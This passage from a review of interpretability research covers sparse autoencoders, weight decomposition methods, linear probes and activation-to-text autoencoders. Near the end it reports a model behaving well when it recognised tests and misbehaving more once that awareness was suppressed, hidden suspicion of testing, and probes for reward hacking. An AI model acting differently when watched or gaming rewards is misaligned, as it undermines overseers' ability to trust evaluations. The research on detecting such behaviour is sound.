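Peng and colleagues defend the list in a more general way. They accept that activations form curved shapes but say that a list of latents can produce them. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on a Gemini model that turns a whole text into 3,072 numbers. They gave the model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and kept only the activations of twelve latents related to months. When plotted, these activations showed a curved arrangement of the dates like the one in the model's full output. Eight latents did the same for 374 strong colours, entered as web colour codes.

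The plots used only the strengths of the latents, not their directions, so the shape must come from which latents are active together. If a date in late January activates the January latent strongly and the February latent weakly, and the balance shifts as the days pass, the strengths trace a path from one month to the next. December and January overlap too, so the path closes into a loop. Without overlap, the dates would form twelve unconnected groups with no order.

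This shows that curved shapes are compatible with a list, but it is weak evidence that the list is more fundamental. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, and they compared the shapes by eye. Many different lists can also reproduce the same circle. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can produce any point on a circle as a weighted sum of two neighbours, and they still can if all three are rotated by 20 degrees. Reproducing the circle therefore does not show which three directions are the real ones.

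Gurnee and colleagues take a similar position, regarding their ten latents and their curve as two descriptions of one object. The two descriptions still lead to different predictions. If the model represents position on a shape, ordinary inputs should fall between the named values, and small movements there should have gradual effects, even in early layers. If the model represents separate items, the gaps should be mostly empty and behaviour should change in steps, as it does for weekdays. Character counts look more like a shape. Ten latents cover 150 counts, and a difference of one character can decide whether a word fits, although probes of the early layers are typically off by about five.

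Researchers can also look at how later layers use the representation. If two curves have ten latents each, a list of latents may need up to 100 separate connections to describe how the network compares the curves, while a single rotation can describe the same comparison. If those connections followed no common pattern, the rotation would explain nothing and the list would be the better account, but in the line-breaking study they did follow one.

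Another test is whether the boundaries between latents move when researchers train a dictionary of a different size. They should move if they are arbitrary cuts in a continuous curve and stay where they are if the latents are real items. Bhalla and colleagues expect many equally good ways to divide a manifold. But Gurnee and colleagues, whose study makes the strongest case for curves, found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar stretches.

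## The view that the parts to find are mechanisms in the weights

To explain how Claude breaks lines, researchers had to describe two curves and also work out what its attention heads do with them. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun think interpretability should start from operations like these. A network's operations are stored in its weights, so they try to divide the weights into mechanisms and treat activations as what the mechanisms operate on. They began this work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and continued it at Goodfire.

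### What activations owe to the data

Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq argue against starting from activations in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post. An activation is a transformed version of the input, so a pattern in the data can appear in the activations whether or not the network uses it. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone who plotted its activations would see the curve and might think the network had learned it. Chughtai and Bushnaq call the curve a feature of the activations, as opposed to a feature of the model, which the network's computations rely on.

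The computation can also produce misleading patterns. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate *x*². Each contributes a bent line, and the next layer's weights add up the ten lines in fixed proportions. The only direction that matters in the ten-dimensional space of activations is the one that matches those proportions. An SAE trained on the activations would probably miss it, because only the next layer's weights distinguish it from other directions. In a large layer that computes thousands of such functions with shared neurons, the wrong directions the SAE finds might even look interpretable, since each would be loosely related to some task.

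The same problem affects the coloured shapes discussed earlier, where sparsity favours combinations such as "blue square". If later layers read colour and shape separately, the shorter description in terms of combinations is wrong, but one layer's activations cannot show that it is.

These examples count most against methods that study each layer's activations in isolation. Transcoders also use what a layer does with its input, but Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that any existing method in its basic form handles all their examples. They propose decomposing the weights directly as one remedy.

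### Three requirements on a mechanism

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) turned this proposal into a method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for other lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may depend on neurons scattered over several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single parameter component can store it. Removing that component should worsen the predictions that depend on the fact without affecting others.

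They place three requirements on the components:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible, so it should involve few layers and few directions.

Without the first requirement, a method could imitate the network using weights the network does not have. Without the last, the whole network would count as one component. Minimality favours specialised components over a list of every neuron, which would be accurate but unnecessarily long.

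If a set of components meets all three requirements, Braun and colleagues call its members the network's mechanisms. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. The definition might also explain why some latents have similar directions, as other researchers had found for a latent for Einstein and latents for physics. Braun and colleagues think these directions are similar because the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to all of them.

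### A matrix made of two pieces

A small example shows how the requirements select one decomposition over another. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix. To calculate each output, the network multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in one row of the matrix, then adds the products. Suppose a matrix *W* receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | *W* | *P*₁ | *P*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
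| First row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Output for (1, −1) | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

*P*₁ and *P*₂ add up to *W*, and only one of them is needed for each input. For example, halving or removing *P*₂ does not change the output for (1, 1). Each piece is also simple because it has rank one, meaning that its output lies along one direction and is proportional to how far the input extends along another. Nobody could find these pieces by examining the weights individually, since both contribute to every number in *W*.

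Splitting *W* into its two columns would also give two rank-one pieces that add up to *W*. But the network would need both pieces for each input, so *P*₁ and *P*₂ better satisfy minimality.

### From attributions to random ablation

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with components filled with arbitrary numbers and trains them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output, then adjusts the components with the highest estimates so that together they reproduce the network's output without the others. Two penalties keep the sum of the components close to the original weights and keep each component simple.

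Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found components that largely matched the individual functions. When the researchers removed half the components but kept those for the functions in use, the output usually changed little. It changed much more when they also removed the components for the functions in use. Some components partly computed a second function, and this happened more often in a network with the 50 neurons split across two layers.

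APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researchers had to guess how many components an input would need. Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method (SPD) divides each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. In place of gradients, a second network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, for the current input. A value of 1 means that the original network needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that it does not. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a strength

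*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed subcomponent always stays at full strength, while an unneeded one can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises any change in the network's output, and it also penalises high values of *g*. The second network therefore has to mark as few subcomponents as possible as needed, but it pays for leaving out one that matters.

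SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network tested, including some that APD could hardly decompose. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended the approach to small transformers.

### What the adversary rules out

The test leaves unneeded subcomponents partly switched on because, if it removed them all, a method could pass by adding artificial pieces. In the toy example, suppose the network also receives the input (1, 0), for which *W* gives (3, 1). This input needs both *P*₁ and *P*₂. A method could add a piece *Q*, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), that gives (3, 1) by itself, and a piece −*Q* so that the pieces still sum to *W*. Each input would then need only one piece to get the right answer.

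*Q* doesn't correspond to a separate step in the computation, and the cheat fails when other pieces are left on. If *P*₁ stays on alongside *Q*, the output for (1, 0) becomes (5, 3). If *Q* stays on for the input (1, 1) while −*Q* is off, the output is (7, 5) instead of (4, 4).

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the extreme version of this cheat, in which a method invents one component for each text in its data. These components would form a look-up table that reproduces the network's behaviour on those texts but contains no information about how the network works. They therefore require that the output stay the same when any combination of unneeded subcomponents is removed, fully or partly. This requirement also allows explanations of single texts to be combined, because the subcomponents needed for one text cannot disrupt the explanation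 of another.

Random ablation checks this requirement only on average. Suppose 200 unneeded pieces form 100 pairs, and in each pair one piece adds 1 to some output while the other subtracts 1. If each piece is kept at a random strength, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 4. But keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one produces an error of 100.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) searches for such worst cases during training. An optimiser called the adversary adjusts the strengths of the unneeded subcomponents to change the output as much as it can, while training adjusts the decomposition to limit that change. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without an adversary, training produced decompositions in which some choices of strengths made the predictions worse than random guesses.

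An adversary can also be too strong. In superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. If the adversary's strengths were chosen separately for each text, it could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction and break even a correct decomposition. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use one set of strengths for a whole batch of texts, so the adversary has to rely on systematic flaws. They have no firm answer to how resistant a decomposition should be.

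VPD also strengthens the simplicity requirement, because a single rank-one subcomponent can serve two unrelated purposes. It adds a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent that the network needs half the time than for two combined that it needs a quarter of the time each.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which 28 million are outside the tables that convert between tokens and activations. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices. The method used 9,972, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token, or about 2%.

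They then measured how well versions of the decomposed model predicted text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as each version.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
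| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The reduced models generated text mostly similar to the original's, but by the compute measure they had lost much of what the original learned late in training. They did even worse against the adversary. After it had searched for 20 steps, their predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. A model that gave every token the same probability would score no more than 11, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can still wreck the output.

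Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. With each method's usual training, VPD preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives, although VPD was still more robust to forms of ablation that it had not been trained on. To compare readability, they had a language model pick out the one text in a set that did not activate a given part. When they ignored subcomponents with a causal importance below 0.1, the rest did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed at around 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when they varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra latents available.

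### Mechanisms that span attention heads

VPD has a clearer advantage in attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to decompose. An attention head compares two lists of numbers, a query for the current token and a key for an earlier one. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but the weights for all the heads in a layer are stored in the same matrices, so a subcomponent can extend across several heads.

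In the model's second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to the previous few tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, active on punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text.

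A more specialised pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual". The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, so the mechanism seems able to make mistakes.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. They found a circuit of six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895. One route carried information about the princess's gender forward to the word "lost", and the other used the verb to make pronouns like "her" more likely. The circuit was incomplete, though, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary varied the other subcomponents. A circuit trained to withstand the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The two routes were still the most important in the larger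 circuit, but the six subcomponents alone could not suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits found by methods without an adversary are similarly incomplete.

Researchers can also test a subcomponent by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that was active on the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". Changing the direction it writes made the model complete emoticons with "o", as in a shocked face. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents this as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms. However, the researchers deliberately chose an easy example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, adjusting one subcomponent labelled as exclusively about German during training worked better than adjusting a broader selection.

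### Larger models and narrower targets

A 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and fully decomposing a leading model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, make the task smaller by decomposing only the parts of the weights needed to process chosen inputs. They leave the rest of each weight matrix as a single remainder. During training, the adversary weakens this remainder on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents must account for the model's behavior on those inputs without relying on it. The remainder stays on for other text.

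Vigouroux and Sharkey isolated 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but failed on other languages.

They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token tables. Python programmers usually abbreviate the software libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both abbreviations. The researchers found subcomponents specific to each abbreviation and swapped the directions those subcomponents write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than successful ablation, because the subcomponents were not trained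 to be swapped. But facts that a model uses in many contexts will probably be harder to edit than short memorised phrases.

If a network has two mechanisms for the same job, either method might find only one of them, since one is enough to reproduce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey think the risk may be greater for the targeted version, where the other mechanism could be left in the remainder.

### Pieces that always work together

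These methods separate mechanisms by finding inputs that need one but not another. In the toy example, if every input needed both *P*₁ and *P*₂, minimality would give no reason to prefer them to the two columns of *W*. A VPD researcher accepted this limitation in the comments on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong post announcing the method. If a layer used many circuits on every token, VPD would have trouble separating them. It can find a mechanism that is nearly always active, as it did for attention to recent tokens, as long as other mechanisms are not always active with it. The limitation could matter for safety if a model pursued some goal in everything it did.

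*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) raises a related objection. A weight matrix can usually be divided in many ways, and the weights alone do not determine which division matches the mechanisms the model uses on real activations. The paper proposes decomposing activations and weights together. APD, SPD and VPD already rely on data to some extent, because they run texts through the network to find which pieces it needs. If a hidden trigger never appeared in those texts, the weights behind it would still be included in the sum of the pieces, but nothing in the training would separate them from the rest.

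The results also vary between runs. When researchers decomposed the four-layer model from different random starting points and matched up the most similar subcomponents, the directions they read and write had average similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The targeted decompositions of the numpy and pandas prompts were much more consistent.

A subcomponent is also only a piece of one matrix, whereas the mechanism for "the sky is blue" might extend over many. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by looking for the shortest description of which groups the model needs on each token. With 10,000 groups, naming one takes about 13 bits. If the model always needs two subcomponents together, merging them shortens the description by about 13 bits each time. If it often needs one without the other, merging them means the description often includes a subcomponent the model doesn't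 need. How much this counts against merging depends on a setting that the researchers chose without careful tuning. Their procedure also considers only subcomponents that the model needs on the same token, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different places in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups. VPD has therefore produced a list of readable pieces, but not yet the list of whole mechanisms that Braun and colleagues set out to find.

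### Mechanisms without concepts

None of the three requirements mentions people, so a network could meet them all with mechanisms that nobody has a name for. Braun and colleagues regard this as an advantage because their definition does not exclude concepts that people have yet to discover. They think of a parameter component as a step in the network's procedure rather than a representation of part of its input. Attention to the previous token is clearly such a step, since it helps the model with almost every subject but does not represent any of them.

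An inspector would still need to know what the steps are about. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that someone who understood every weight in a classifier that separates A from B couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were. The same weights might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

Researchers name subcomponents much as they name latents, by reading the texts where the model's output depends on them, and the results can be just as untidy. The subcomponent that carried information about the princess's gender was active on female names and sentences about women, but also in a range of other contexts, many of them scientific. It may combine two mechanisms that VPD failed to separate, or it may perform a single step whose purpose nobody has recognised.

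## The view that people should choose the concepts and test for them

After dividing a network into mechanisms, an inspector still has to work out what each one is about. Many researchers instead start by choosing a concept that matters to them, such as harmful intent. They collect texts with and without it, then test whether they can distinguish the two groups using the network's activations. This approach doesn't require a complete list of what the network has learned, but it can only detect concepts that researchers think to test for.

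### Linear probes

The standard tool is the linear probe, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If *h* is the activation, the probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays fixed. Suppose a probe for the past tense has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1 after training. For a verb with the activation (2, 1), the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. For a verb with the activation (0, 1), the total is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The weights *w* also define a direction, and if the probe is successful, that direction is a candidate for the part of the network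 that carries the concept.

In a probe's dataset, the examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a part of the network that responds to politicians from one that responds to all political content, such as "The Democratic Party". If the examples that aren't politicians are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a part that responds to politicians from one that responds to people in general. A researcher who chooses the concept must therefore also anticipate what it might be confused with.

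### Concept activation vectors

A successful probe does not show whether the concept affects the network's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this question for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras, they collected pictures of stripes and a random set of other pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for stripes.

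They then calculated how quickly the network's zebra score would rise if the activation for a zebra picture moved slightly along *v*:

*S* = *v* · ∇(zebra score)

Here ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* is 0.38, so moving towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. Even a meaningless direction will have some score, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random pictures and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from those of random directions.

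The method lets people test a network for concepts in their own vocabulary without knowing anything about its internals. Kim and colleagues tried it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease, with signs that doctors look for as the concepts. However, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an existing activation, and a vector trained on striped pictures may also pick up anything else those pictures have in common.

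### When a probe learns the task itself

A more basic objection is that the probe itself may have learned the concept that researchers credit the network with learning. Any activation that preserves all the information in a sentence also preserves the information needed to work out each word's part of speech. A powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples could therefore learn to identify parts of speech even if the network had never computed them.

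Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

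selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is better evidence, although even a linear probe can memorise a great deal. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably make the larger probes more selective.

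Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but they were less selective on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be able to identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

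The control score therefore depends partly on the network, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection. Its method, which finds information by prompting a language model, scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, but a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. If that were true, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation.

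*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random tags take more bits to send than a regular pattern because the probe has to memorise each one separately. The measure can therefore show that a probe is memorising even when its accuracy does not.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt the random labels to the shortcuts that might raise a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into a run without such reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the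 labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Mine and yours on the Othello board

Control tasks cannot show that a network uses the information a probe finds. The best-known attempt to show such use involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but after training only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

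The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer of the network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, but on about a quarter when given activations from an untrained network. The network therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a way that a linear probe could not decode.

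To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. They let the remaining layers run and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone, which showed that the network used the board state to predict moves. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not just recalling positions from its training data.

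*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network predicts moves for both sides and represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were over 99% accurate in the later layers.

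A little algebra shows why the choice of labels made such a difference. Let *s* be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black whenever *s* and *t* are equal:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | *s* | *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
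| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for black would need weights that make *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t* + *b* positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. Adding the first and last totals gives 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. Adding the middle two also gives 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No such weights exist, even though *s* and *t* together determine the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *s* and *t*, but then the probe itself computes the colour.

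Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by pushing its activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researcher may have tested for the wrong concept. In Othello, researchers had few alternative concepts to try because the rules fix what a player needs to know. A language model's representation of deception could differ from the human concept in many more ways.

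### SAEs against simpler methods

If an SAE's latents are the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks such as recognising harmful requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea on the open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user intended harm, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmful-looking texts with innocent instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

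They expected probes built from a few SAE latents to cope better with these changes than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any accidental pattern in an activation. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

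Linear probes also did worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe assembled one from many others. In the second case, the SAE would describe the model accurately but still be worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

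In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They tested conditions in which readable latents might be expected to help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and picking the best method for each dataset by validation score gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they also note that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better without a matching gain on such tasks.

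A third study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested both detection and steering. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of an SAE's latents, which might have been expected to favour the SAE. The detection score runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. The table gives averages over two sizes of Gemma 2.

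| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from labels that pointed to the wrong latent. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92. This did not help with steering, where prompting the model worked far better than any of the directions.

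The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst in the table for steering. This may be because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction along which the network writes it, just as an SAE's detectors can differ from its decoder columns. Suppose the first number in an activation is the strength of a concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to remove the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the network writes the concept along (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number.

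Later work improved the SAE's results in steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, separated latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that push the output towards it. Keeping only the latents with a strong effect on the output multiplied steering scores by two to three and made them competitive with those of methods trained on labelled data.

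Supervised probes remain hard to beat for detection, as Shone and Dunlap also found with single neurons. Probes also need so little compute that they can run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the probes can work in real time and at scale.

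### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these negative results all come from tasks where a researcher named the concept in advance and then tried to detect it or steer with it. Labelled examples carry a lot of information about a known concept, so an SAE trained without them starts at a disadvantage. SAEs are strongest in tasks where nobody knows what to label, such as finding out which properties of a text predict some outcome or why a model behaves oddly.

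In the DeepMind study, for example, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the researchers noticed through SAE latents that the two sets had accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences before running the comparison, which probably made the linear probes look better.

Other methods can also be used for discovery, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. In their reply, Peng, Movva and colleagues explain why SAEs do worse than other methods on known concepts, but separate comparisons are needed to show whether SAEs are the best tool for finding unknown ones.

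### Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision

After their harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others on the same team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

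The researchers now tie each project to a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal, so that they don't fool themselves. They say they spent six months improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in SAEs but learned little about whether SAEs would make models understandable, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

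Supporters of this view use Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They needed a direction for only this one concept, which they had chosen in advance, and didn't have to list the model's other concepts.

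The team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time. One commenter on the post objected that important scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work before they did it. The team answers that it would leave room for exploration but limit the time spent on it and check the results against a proxy task. That would still discourage work whose value no current task can measure, which may include making a complete list of a network's concepts.

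### Translating activations into text

A probe is trained to answer a single question. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible method, in which a language model is trained to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. This training requires activations paired with correct answers, which researchers can supply only where they already know what an activation contains.

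Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An SAE also compresses and rebuilds activations, but it uses a list of latents instead of ordinary language. The rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

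The two copies could learn a private code, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true or even readable. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text and then penalised large departures from that starting point. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

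The explanations have helped to solve a real problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Russian kept appearing in the explanations long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

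The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation would change what the model does. In one case, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme and the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

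Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the explanations showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion in its own text. In a sample of real conversations, they showed them less than 1% of the time. Nobody can check the explanations against the model's beliefs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less frequent when the test scenarios were more realistic, as they should if the explanations are accurate.

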